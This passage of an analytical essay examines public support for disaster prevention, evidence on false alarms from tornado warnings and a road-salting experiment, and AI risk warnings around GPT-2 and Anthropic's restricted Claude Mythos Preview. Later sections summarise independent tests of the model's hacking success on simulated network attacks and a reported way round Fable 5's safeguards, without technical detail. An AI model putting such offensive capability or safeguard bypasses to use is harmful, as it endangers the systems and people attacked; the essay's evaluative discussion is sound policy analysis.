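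Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster did not favour preparedness more than people who hadn't. They got the same result from respondents' own accounts and from records of damage and injuries in respondents' counties. More patient people did favour preparedness more.

Information about the benefits of preparedness modestly increased support for it. Uninformed respondents gave preparedness an average of $44 million. Those who read that better preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more.

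Price had little effect on support for prevention in a survey by Bechtel and Mannino. They described a dam that would save $20 million whenever a river flooded, which it did once every ten years. They told some people that the dam would cost $2 million, which it would recoup in about a year on average, and others that it would cost $14 million, which would take about seven. Yet average support was 68 out of 100 at the low price and 63 at the high one. Even when a survey states a cost, the answers may reflect a general liking for prevention more than a judgement that it is worth the money.

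Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and reminded them that higher spending might mean higher taxes. When asked whether prevention or relief should come first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Prevention also had majority support among Trump voters and people who distrusted the government. A second survey in 2023 found a similar preference, although support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points as the Covid-19 pandemic receded.

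They then described governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had avoided doing so. Spending more on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more spending on prevention and by 1.5 points with more spending on relief.

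Smaller studies have had similar results. Kim's *Prevention or Relief*, a student project with 397 online participants, described a flood policy that would cost each taxpayer about $100 and found no sign that people preferred relief. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report that Anderson's team told people how much their state was spending, and that on average they wanted about six times as much spent on each. People who wanted such large increases in both may not have thought hard about the cost.

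### Liking prevention and not voting on it

The survey and election results can both be right. In the survey, everyone learned what the governor had spent. In a real election, a flooded family knows that a relief cheque has arrived, but few people know that their state has strengthened a dam.

Suppose 60% of voters hear about a relief payment, 5% hear about a prevention programme, and both groups respond as people did in the survey. Relief then raises the share who will definitely vote for the governor by 0.9 points (60% of 1.5), and prevention by 0.5 points (5% of 9.9). A researcher looking only at election results would conclude that voters preferred relief, although those who knew about both liked prevention far more.

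Politicians' beliefs may keep voters uninformed. Gilens and colleagues, summarising work by Anderson's team, write that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief. A legislator who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to advertise it, so voters don't hear about it and give no credit for it. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators respond to what they think voters want but are still more willing to spend on relief.

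A flood can also help voters tell a careful mayor from a negligent one, which is hard to do beforehand. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) shows that disasters can change election results even if voters are perfectly rational, because they change what voters can learn about the people in office. So if voters ignore preparedness in years without floods, that doesn't prove they are short-sighted.

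Referendums remove much of the information problem, since the ballot paper describes the measure. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums in a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%. The results show that voters will pay for prevention when asked, but not that they prefer it to other good causes.

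### When voters can't tell prevention from waste

Even well-informed voters may have a reason to punish useful prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't. In the model, voters are certain that politicians spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect those politicians at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

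A simplified example shows how that could be rational. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest and 20% are self-serving. An expensive prevention programme is useful in one term out of five, but voters can't tell which terms those are. Honest politicians fund it only when it is useful, while self-serving ones always fund it because their friends get the contracts.

Among 100 politicians, 16 honest ones and all 20 self-serving ones will fund the programme. A voter who sees the spending should therefore infer a 56% chance (20 / 36) that the politician is self-serving. A randomly chosen challenger has only a 20% chance of being self-serving, so the voter has good reason to prefer the challenger.

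Honest politicians can foresee that funding the programme will make voters suspicious of them. If they want to stay in office, they will refuse to fund it even when it is useful. Anyone who still funds it then looks even more suspicious, so self-serving politicians who value their jobs will refuse too. Since nobody funds prevention, voters learn nothing from a politician's failure to fund it, and they re-elect the incumbent because a challenger would do the same.

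*Who Do You Trust* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023) describes an experiment in which people played a game where citizens could contribute money to prevent a disaster. Only the leaders knew how much prevention would cost, and they could exaggerate the amount. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that when leaders profited from excess contributions, citizens trusted them less and gave less.

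Gilens and colleagues reply that their respondents didn't find the risk of corruption a particularly strong reason to prefer relief. But they had defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the money has an honest purpose. Gailmard and Patty's problem arises when voters have to judge the purpose for themselves.

Short, one of the three researchers, attached a similar condition when he summarised the findings for politicians in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). He said a backlash was unlikely if the spending wasn't wasteful, had support from both parties and came with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. Politicians can provide that explanation themselves, but to show that the money isn't wasted, they need an evaluation by someone who doesn't profit from the programme.

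### What carries over to AI

The $15 figure doesn't apply to AI. Healy and Malhotra could estimate it because natural disasters are common. In 95% of their cases, the county had suffered at least one event that did $50,000 or more in damage in the three years before an election. They could therefore see that damage fell where preparedness spending had risen. Nobody can make that comparison for an AI catastrophe, so a campaigner who claims that $1 of AI safety saves $15 is citing an estimate for natural disaster preparedness.

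Their way of measuring votes wouldn't work either. A levee protects some counties and not others, but testing a frontier model protects every county about equally. If voters rewarded a president for funding CAISI, the effect would be part of the national swing, along with everything else voters liked or disliked about the president.

The surveys are a better guide, because they found support for prevention that didn't depend on personal experience. Americans also support asteroid defence, though none of them has lived through a catastrophic impact. But everyone in the disaster surveys knew that floods and hurricanes happen, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe may see no reason to pay to prevent one.

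Doubters would also be harder to persuade about AI. Bechtel and Mannino could tell people what preparation would have saved in a real hurricane. Campaigners have no such figure for an AI catastrophe, but they could give one for smaller harms, such as the cost of a cyber attack that better safeguards would have stopped.

A poll that asks whether the government should spend more on AI safety, without giving a sum, can't distinguish support for spending a few cents per person from support for spending hundreds of dollars. CAISI's $10 million a year is about 3 cents for each American, and AISI's planned £60 million is less than £1 for each person in Britain. Spending a third of 1% of American GDP, which Jones considers easy to justify, would cost about $290 per American each year.

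Most of the burden of AI precautions falls outside the public budget, so a good survey question about AI rules would specify what people would have to give up. For example, it could ask whether they would accept a strict testing requirement if it delayed new medical tools by a year. The dam experiment suggests asking different groups about delays of different lengths. If support is almost the same for a one-month delay as for a three-year delay, respondents are probably expressing a general wish for safety.

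The problem Gailmard and Patty describe is likely to be worse for AI than for floods. An engineer can inspect a levee and tell a journalist whether it is sound, but even specialists struggle to tell whether AI safety research is working. Voters who suspect that a programme mainly benefits AI companies or officials will therefore find it hard to check whether they are right.

Britain's decision to fund the National Agentic Security Unit after a series of AI hacking incidents resembles California's flood spending after Katrina. If public interest fades, as it seems to have done in New Orleans, the unit's next budget may be harder to win. Incidents can also lead governments to spend on measures that voters can see. Healy and Malhotra suggest that this may have happened with airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

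The choice between prevention and relief also makes less sense for the worst AI harms. A government can pay people to rebuild after a flood, but human extinction would leave no one to compensate. Voters would be choosing between lowering the risk and getting AI's possible benefits sooner. People who prefer flood prevention to relief payments might still refuse to wait longer for a new cancer drug.

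## False alarms and trust in later AI warnings

Reviewers of the 1976 and 2009 influenza programmes feared that false alarms would reduce public trust in health authorities, but they had little evidence for this. Tornado warnings allow a better test, because American forecasters issue many of them and most are false alarms.

### Tornado warnings

If false alarms make people ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this pattern in American casualties from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, holding other factors constant. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and injuries 14–32% higher.

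They also found that reducing false alarms saved about as many lives as giving people more time to prepare. If a weather service issued warnings more readily, it would miss fewer tornadoes, but the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit on these estimates.

Casualty figures don't show what people did when they heard a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done. The interviews took place between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. Nationally, 74% of tornado warnings had been false alarms over the previous five years.

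People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to act. Based on the published coefficients, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter about 39% lower, where the ratio was ten percentage points higher. Other factors mattered more, such as having no family emergency plan, which reduced the odds of acting as much as a 38-percentage-point increase in the ratio.

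People hardly noticed the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although the official false-alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Of the two measures, only the official ratio predicted whether people acted. These results don't fit the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers know he has lied to them.

People may learn from experience without keeping count, or the counties may have differed in some other way that affected behaviour. Everyone in a county shares the same official ratio, so the 804 interviews provide only 17 ratios to compare, and a few unusual counties could produce the result. Only 11% of the sampled households took part, and Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the finding.

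*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later survey of people in the southeastern United States, did not find the same effect. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods had also mostly found no cry-wolf effect.

False alarms may therefore do some harm, but the evidence is mixed, and nobody has shown that people simply stop listening.

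### An experiment with salt

An experiment can vary the number of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had psychology students play the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. If the roads were unsalted and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

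Most students also got advice from a computer, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold. LeClerc varied the threshold between groups. The table shows the results for each threshold, including how much of a two-month budget of $70,000 a student would have left by always following the advice.

| Threshold for advising salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Money left |
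|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $14,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $0 |

Nearly two in three warnings from the best advice were false alarms. The advice with the fewest false alarms missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, which left the company with nothing.

Trust fell as false alarms rose. Among students who got only advice, it averaged 2.69 out of 6 with the 30% threshold and 2.29 with the 10% threshold. Compliance was also lower at the 10% threshold, where the students' choices matched the advice only 5% more often than the choices of people who never saw it, compared with 11% at the 20% threshold. In PR Newswire's press release *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the researchers described this as the first significant cry-wolf effect they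 knew of in a controlled experiment on weather decisions, though its size was moderate.

Some of the drop in compliance reflected students' good judgement, because the 10% threshold produced worse advice as well as more false alarms. At a 12% chance of freezing, it advised students to salt, which costs $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $600.

Telling students the probability helped more than reducing false alarms. At the 20% threshold, it lowered the average expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 a night to $991, and their choices matched the advice 20% more often than those of people who weren't told the probability. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance. LeClerc and Joslyn reached the same conclusion in the published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015).

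Stating a probability can also discourage people from taking a worthwhile precaution. In earlier experiments by LeClerc, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. On nights when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a forecast temperature, apparently because the low number made salting look unnecessary.

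One remedy he considered was to say how much higher a risk is than usual. He cited an estimate that a smoker's chance of lung cancer is only about 1.25%, but almost six times a non-smoker's. He noted that such comparisons can make people too cautious. They would also be hard to make for an AI catastrophe, because it has no usual rate.

The students also learned each night whether the warning had been right, but people warned about a dangerous AI model may wait years to find out, or never know.

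### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fluent English. It released a small version but held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

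OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The company was already losing control of the technology by August, when two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, so withholding the full model was giving the public little extra protection. OpenAI's detection software caught about 95% of the model's writing.

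Ending a precaution can show what would have happened without it. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, and the flood of fakes it had described did not follow. That is much better evidence of a false alarm than a lack of harm while the precaution was still in place, although the delay had given other people nine months to prepare.

The broader warning was sounder than the one about that model. Criminals have since used Claude in fraud schemes and attempts to write malware, according to cybersecurity researchers cited in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

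In a March 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and linked it to an older belief that dangerous AI might arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release before leaving the company, objected that releasing the model in stages and sharing the lessons was already the gradual approach OpenAI now favoured. He conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but said nobody could be sure of that in 2019.

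Critics complained at the time that the company was spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to check its work. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Nvidia and Caltech, was among the most outspoken.

Brundage is right to judge the decision by what people knew in 2019. The delay was short, researchers had smaller versions to study, and the company had set a date for reconsidering. But OpenAI never said how likely it thought misuse was, so nobody can check whether its caution was proportionate to the risk.

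### Claude Mythos Preview

Several people who worked on GPT-2, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model of its own, Claude Mythos Preview. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have similar tools and wanted to give defenders a head start.

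It described three examples of flaws that software maintainers had already fixed. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The third was a set of flaws in Linux that could be combined to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

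Eleven other organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits, after which they would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. It did not plan to release the Preview to everyone but hoped to offer models of similar ability once it had built better safeguards.

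In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepted the case for holding the model back. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, credited Anthropic with "some admirable restraint" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, but thought the danger was probably smaller than the company claimed. He concluded that governments, not chief executives, should decide what is safe to release. A reader commenting on the post asked whether anyone remembered OpenAI saying something similar about GPT-2.

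Marcus made more specific objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, where he wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He argued that the test was easier than a real attack because sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of a computer, was switched off. He also argued that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models.

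Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the announcement "a marketing post". Her most useful objection, in another article listed by the AI Now Institute, was that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools. The FFmpeg flaw is a partial answer, but a company can always pick one impressive example. A comparison would have to show how many flaws each method finds in the same code, how much it costs and how many mistakes it makes.

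### What outside tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three out of ten attempts.

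The results support both sides. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model completed 16, which fits Marcus's description of an incremental improvement. But an attacker who completes only 16 steps hasn't taken over the network, so a modest average improvement can matter a great deal if it lets some attacks succeed.

Marcus was also right that tests can be easier than reality. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment.

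Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version tested in May passed that limit, finishing the first simulation in six out of ten attempts and the second in three.

### How access widened

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release at this level would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

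Ten days later, Anthropic already had a new model, Fable 5, on general release, with safeguards against cyber misuse. A companion model, Mythos 5, was not open to the public. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and to comply, the company had to switch off both models for every customer.

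The government had apparently learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would stop almost every new release if the government applied the same standard across the industry.

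*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access returned by 1 July. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, depending on their work.

Anthropic's statements in April and June are compatible, since a model with strong safeguards is less dangerous than one without them, but the statements were hard for the public to follow. In ten weeks the company went from warning that one model was too dangerous to release to complaining that officials had overreacted to a danger in the next. It also went from saying that nobody had built good enough safeguards to selling a model that relied on safeguards it called strong. The company may have held Fable to a different standard, or finished the work in a few days, but it had not told outsiders in advance what test the safeguards had to pass.

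### Was the Mythos precaution too large?

In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer attacked the original claim for lacking evidence. He found that the 244-page technical report on the model contained no count of newly discovered flaws and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that do not exist).

Anthropic later published figures that partly answered him, which Ottenheimer sets out. The model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 90.6%, or nearly 1,600, were real. If the same share of the unchecked ones were real, the total would be about 5,600 of the 6,202. But the checkers may have started with the most convincing reports, and a real flaw can be less serious than the model rated it.

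By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic. In October governments took websites offline because of critical flaws that AI models had found in PHP. The danger Anthropic had described in April was real, whereas the warning about GPT-2 seems to have been a false alarm.

Restricting Mythos may not have prevented any attacks, because other developers were not far behind and attackers could already use weaker models. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year. If an open release in April would have raised that by 1% for the two months before Fable, it would have caused roughly $830 million in extra damage. The credits and donations came to at most $104 million, so the restriction would have been worthwhile if the benefits that everyone else lost by waiting two months came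 to less than about $730 million.

Nobody knows either figure, but the calculation suggests that the precaution was not obviously excessive. It was short, it began with the organisations whose software most people depend on, and it gave them time to fix flaws that certainly existed.

A stronger criticism is that the programme reached too few defenders. Anthropic itself expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need access to such tools, but about 200 had it after the June expansion. A hospital outside the group could not use the model to search its own systems for flaws. Fixing flaws had also become slower than finding them, so a head start helped only organisations with enough staff to check and repair what the model found.

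### Marketing, distraction and failed predictions

Some critics consider the evidence about any one model irrelevant because the industry profits from sounding dangerous. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers should treat the documents published with a new model as advertising aimed at customers and investors. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport goes further and would almost entirely discount what AI companies say about their own products.

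A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false. AISI had no stake in Anthropic's sales when it measured the model, and the people who confirmed the flaws could see them in the code. Discounting everything a company says would mean ignoring its admissions, such as the eleven-month gap in its filters that Anthropic disclosed in August.

Critics also argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), gives environmental damage and the exploitation of workers as examples. Khlaaf says Anthropic has focused on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy and paid too little attention to ordinary failures of today's chatbots.

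This objection is more persuasive against warnings about extinction than against warnings about Mythos, since hackers were already attacking hospitals and government agencies. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf made a similar distinction in November, when she separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to established methods of risk assessment. The critics mostly assert, rather than show, that warnings about extinction reduce the effort that goes into addressing present harms.

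The researcher Katja Grace and the blogger Scott Alexander have defended people whose warnings did not come true. They argue that most warnings of unlikely events should be expected not to come true. At a break-even probability of 1.7%, for example, no harm follows about 59 of every 60 precautions. Alexander adds, in *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, that someone who is properly cautious about a growing danger will start warning before it arrives. That person's early warnings will be wrong, and people may stop listening just before the correct one.

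The reply is correct, but an alarmist could use it as an excuse forever. If someone says only that a disaster "could" happen, years without one don't contradict the claim. To tell sound warnings from alarmism, outsiders need to know how likely each person said the disaster was.

Suppose two people each issue 40 separate warnings and put the chance at 5% every time. The sound warner is right about the odds, so two of the 40 events should happen on average. The alarmist exaggerates tenfold, so the true chance of each event is 0.5%. The sound warner has a 13% chance of seeing none of the 40 events happen, and the alarmist has an 82% chance. The alarmist is therefore about six times as likely to produce 40 false alarms. But the sound warner is 17 times as likely to have exactly two of the events happen.

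False alarms about rarer events are much weaker evidence that the warnings are exaggerated. If each warning puts the chance of an event at 1%, and the true chance is either 1% or 0.1%, then 40 warnings in a row without the event are only 1.4 times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. As with scoring forecasts, a useful record needs frequent events and reasonably separate warnings. Five warnings about the same danger in five successive models shouldn't count as five independent tests.

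The two companies have made almost no predictions of this kind that can be scored. OpenAI gave no probabilities for GPT-2, and Anthropic gave none for attacks using Mythos. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. That is better because outsiders can check it by June 2027, but they will have to decide what "many" and "the same class" mean. A much clearer prediction would give the probability that at least three other developers' models will finish AISI's 32-step attack by a given date.

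### Which practices preserve trust

Surveys show that AI companies start with little public trust, but they don't show how the companies' warnings affect it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That question was about the companies' conduct rather than the credibility of their warnings. Someone who distrusts a company might find its warnings more believable because they seem to run against its interests, or might dismiss them as advertising. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to distinguish these two reactions, or to have asked the same people before and after an alarm such as Mythos.

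Experiments support only some of the practices that might help.

| Practice | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Stating a probability | Yes, for weather: better decisions, more compliance and slightly more trust |
| Publishing the evidence and reasoning | Mixed |
| Independent testing | None found |
| Announcing in advance when a precaution will end | None found |

Stating a probability has the best support, though it raised average trust only from 2.49 to 2.74 out of 6 across all the thresholds in the salting experiment. A company that states probabilities in its AI warnings should also explain why a small chance can justify a precaution, because some students in the experiment salted too little when they saw a low probability.

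Explaining may not be enough. In an earlier experiment, LeClerc told students how the computer produced its advice and that following it would benefit them in the long run, but they still ignored it. But he also cites research on car warning systems that linked tolerance of false alarms to being able to recognise their cause. The tornado interviews support this. About 41% of people defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning that didn't come true, while 35% defined it as a warning with no good reason behind it. Publishing evidence could help people tell the two kinds apart.

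For AI, the evidence would have to include failures as well as successes. Anthropic's three examples of old flaws got attention in April, but the later figure of 90.6% was more informative because it also showed how often the model was wrong.

Independent testing makes sense when whoever issues a warning profits from it, and AISI's results gave both Marcus and Anthropic firmer evidence to argue about. But testers need suitable access. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's safeguards sometimes refused a request or passed it to an older model, so outside testers had to decide whether to measure the model itself or the product customers got. Mythos 5 was not publicly available, so most of them could not test it.

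If a developer says in advance what would end a precaution, people can see that the precaution is a response to evidence. OpenAI came close with GPT-2 by promising a public discussion after six months. Anthropic set a 90-day deadline for reporting on Mythos but none for ending the restriction, and said only that it needed better safeguards. It could have promised in April to release a model of similar ability once outside testers had attacked the safeguards for, say, 2,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. When Fable 5 came out in June, customers and officials could then have checked whether its safeguards had passed that test.
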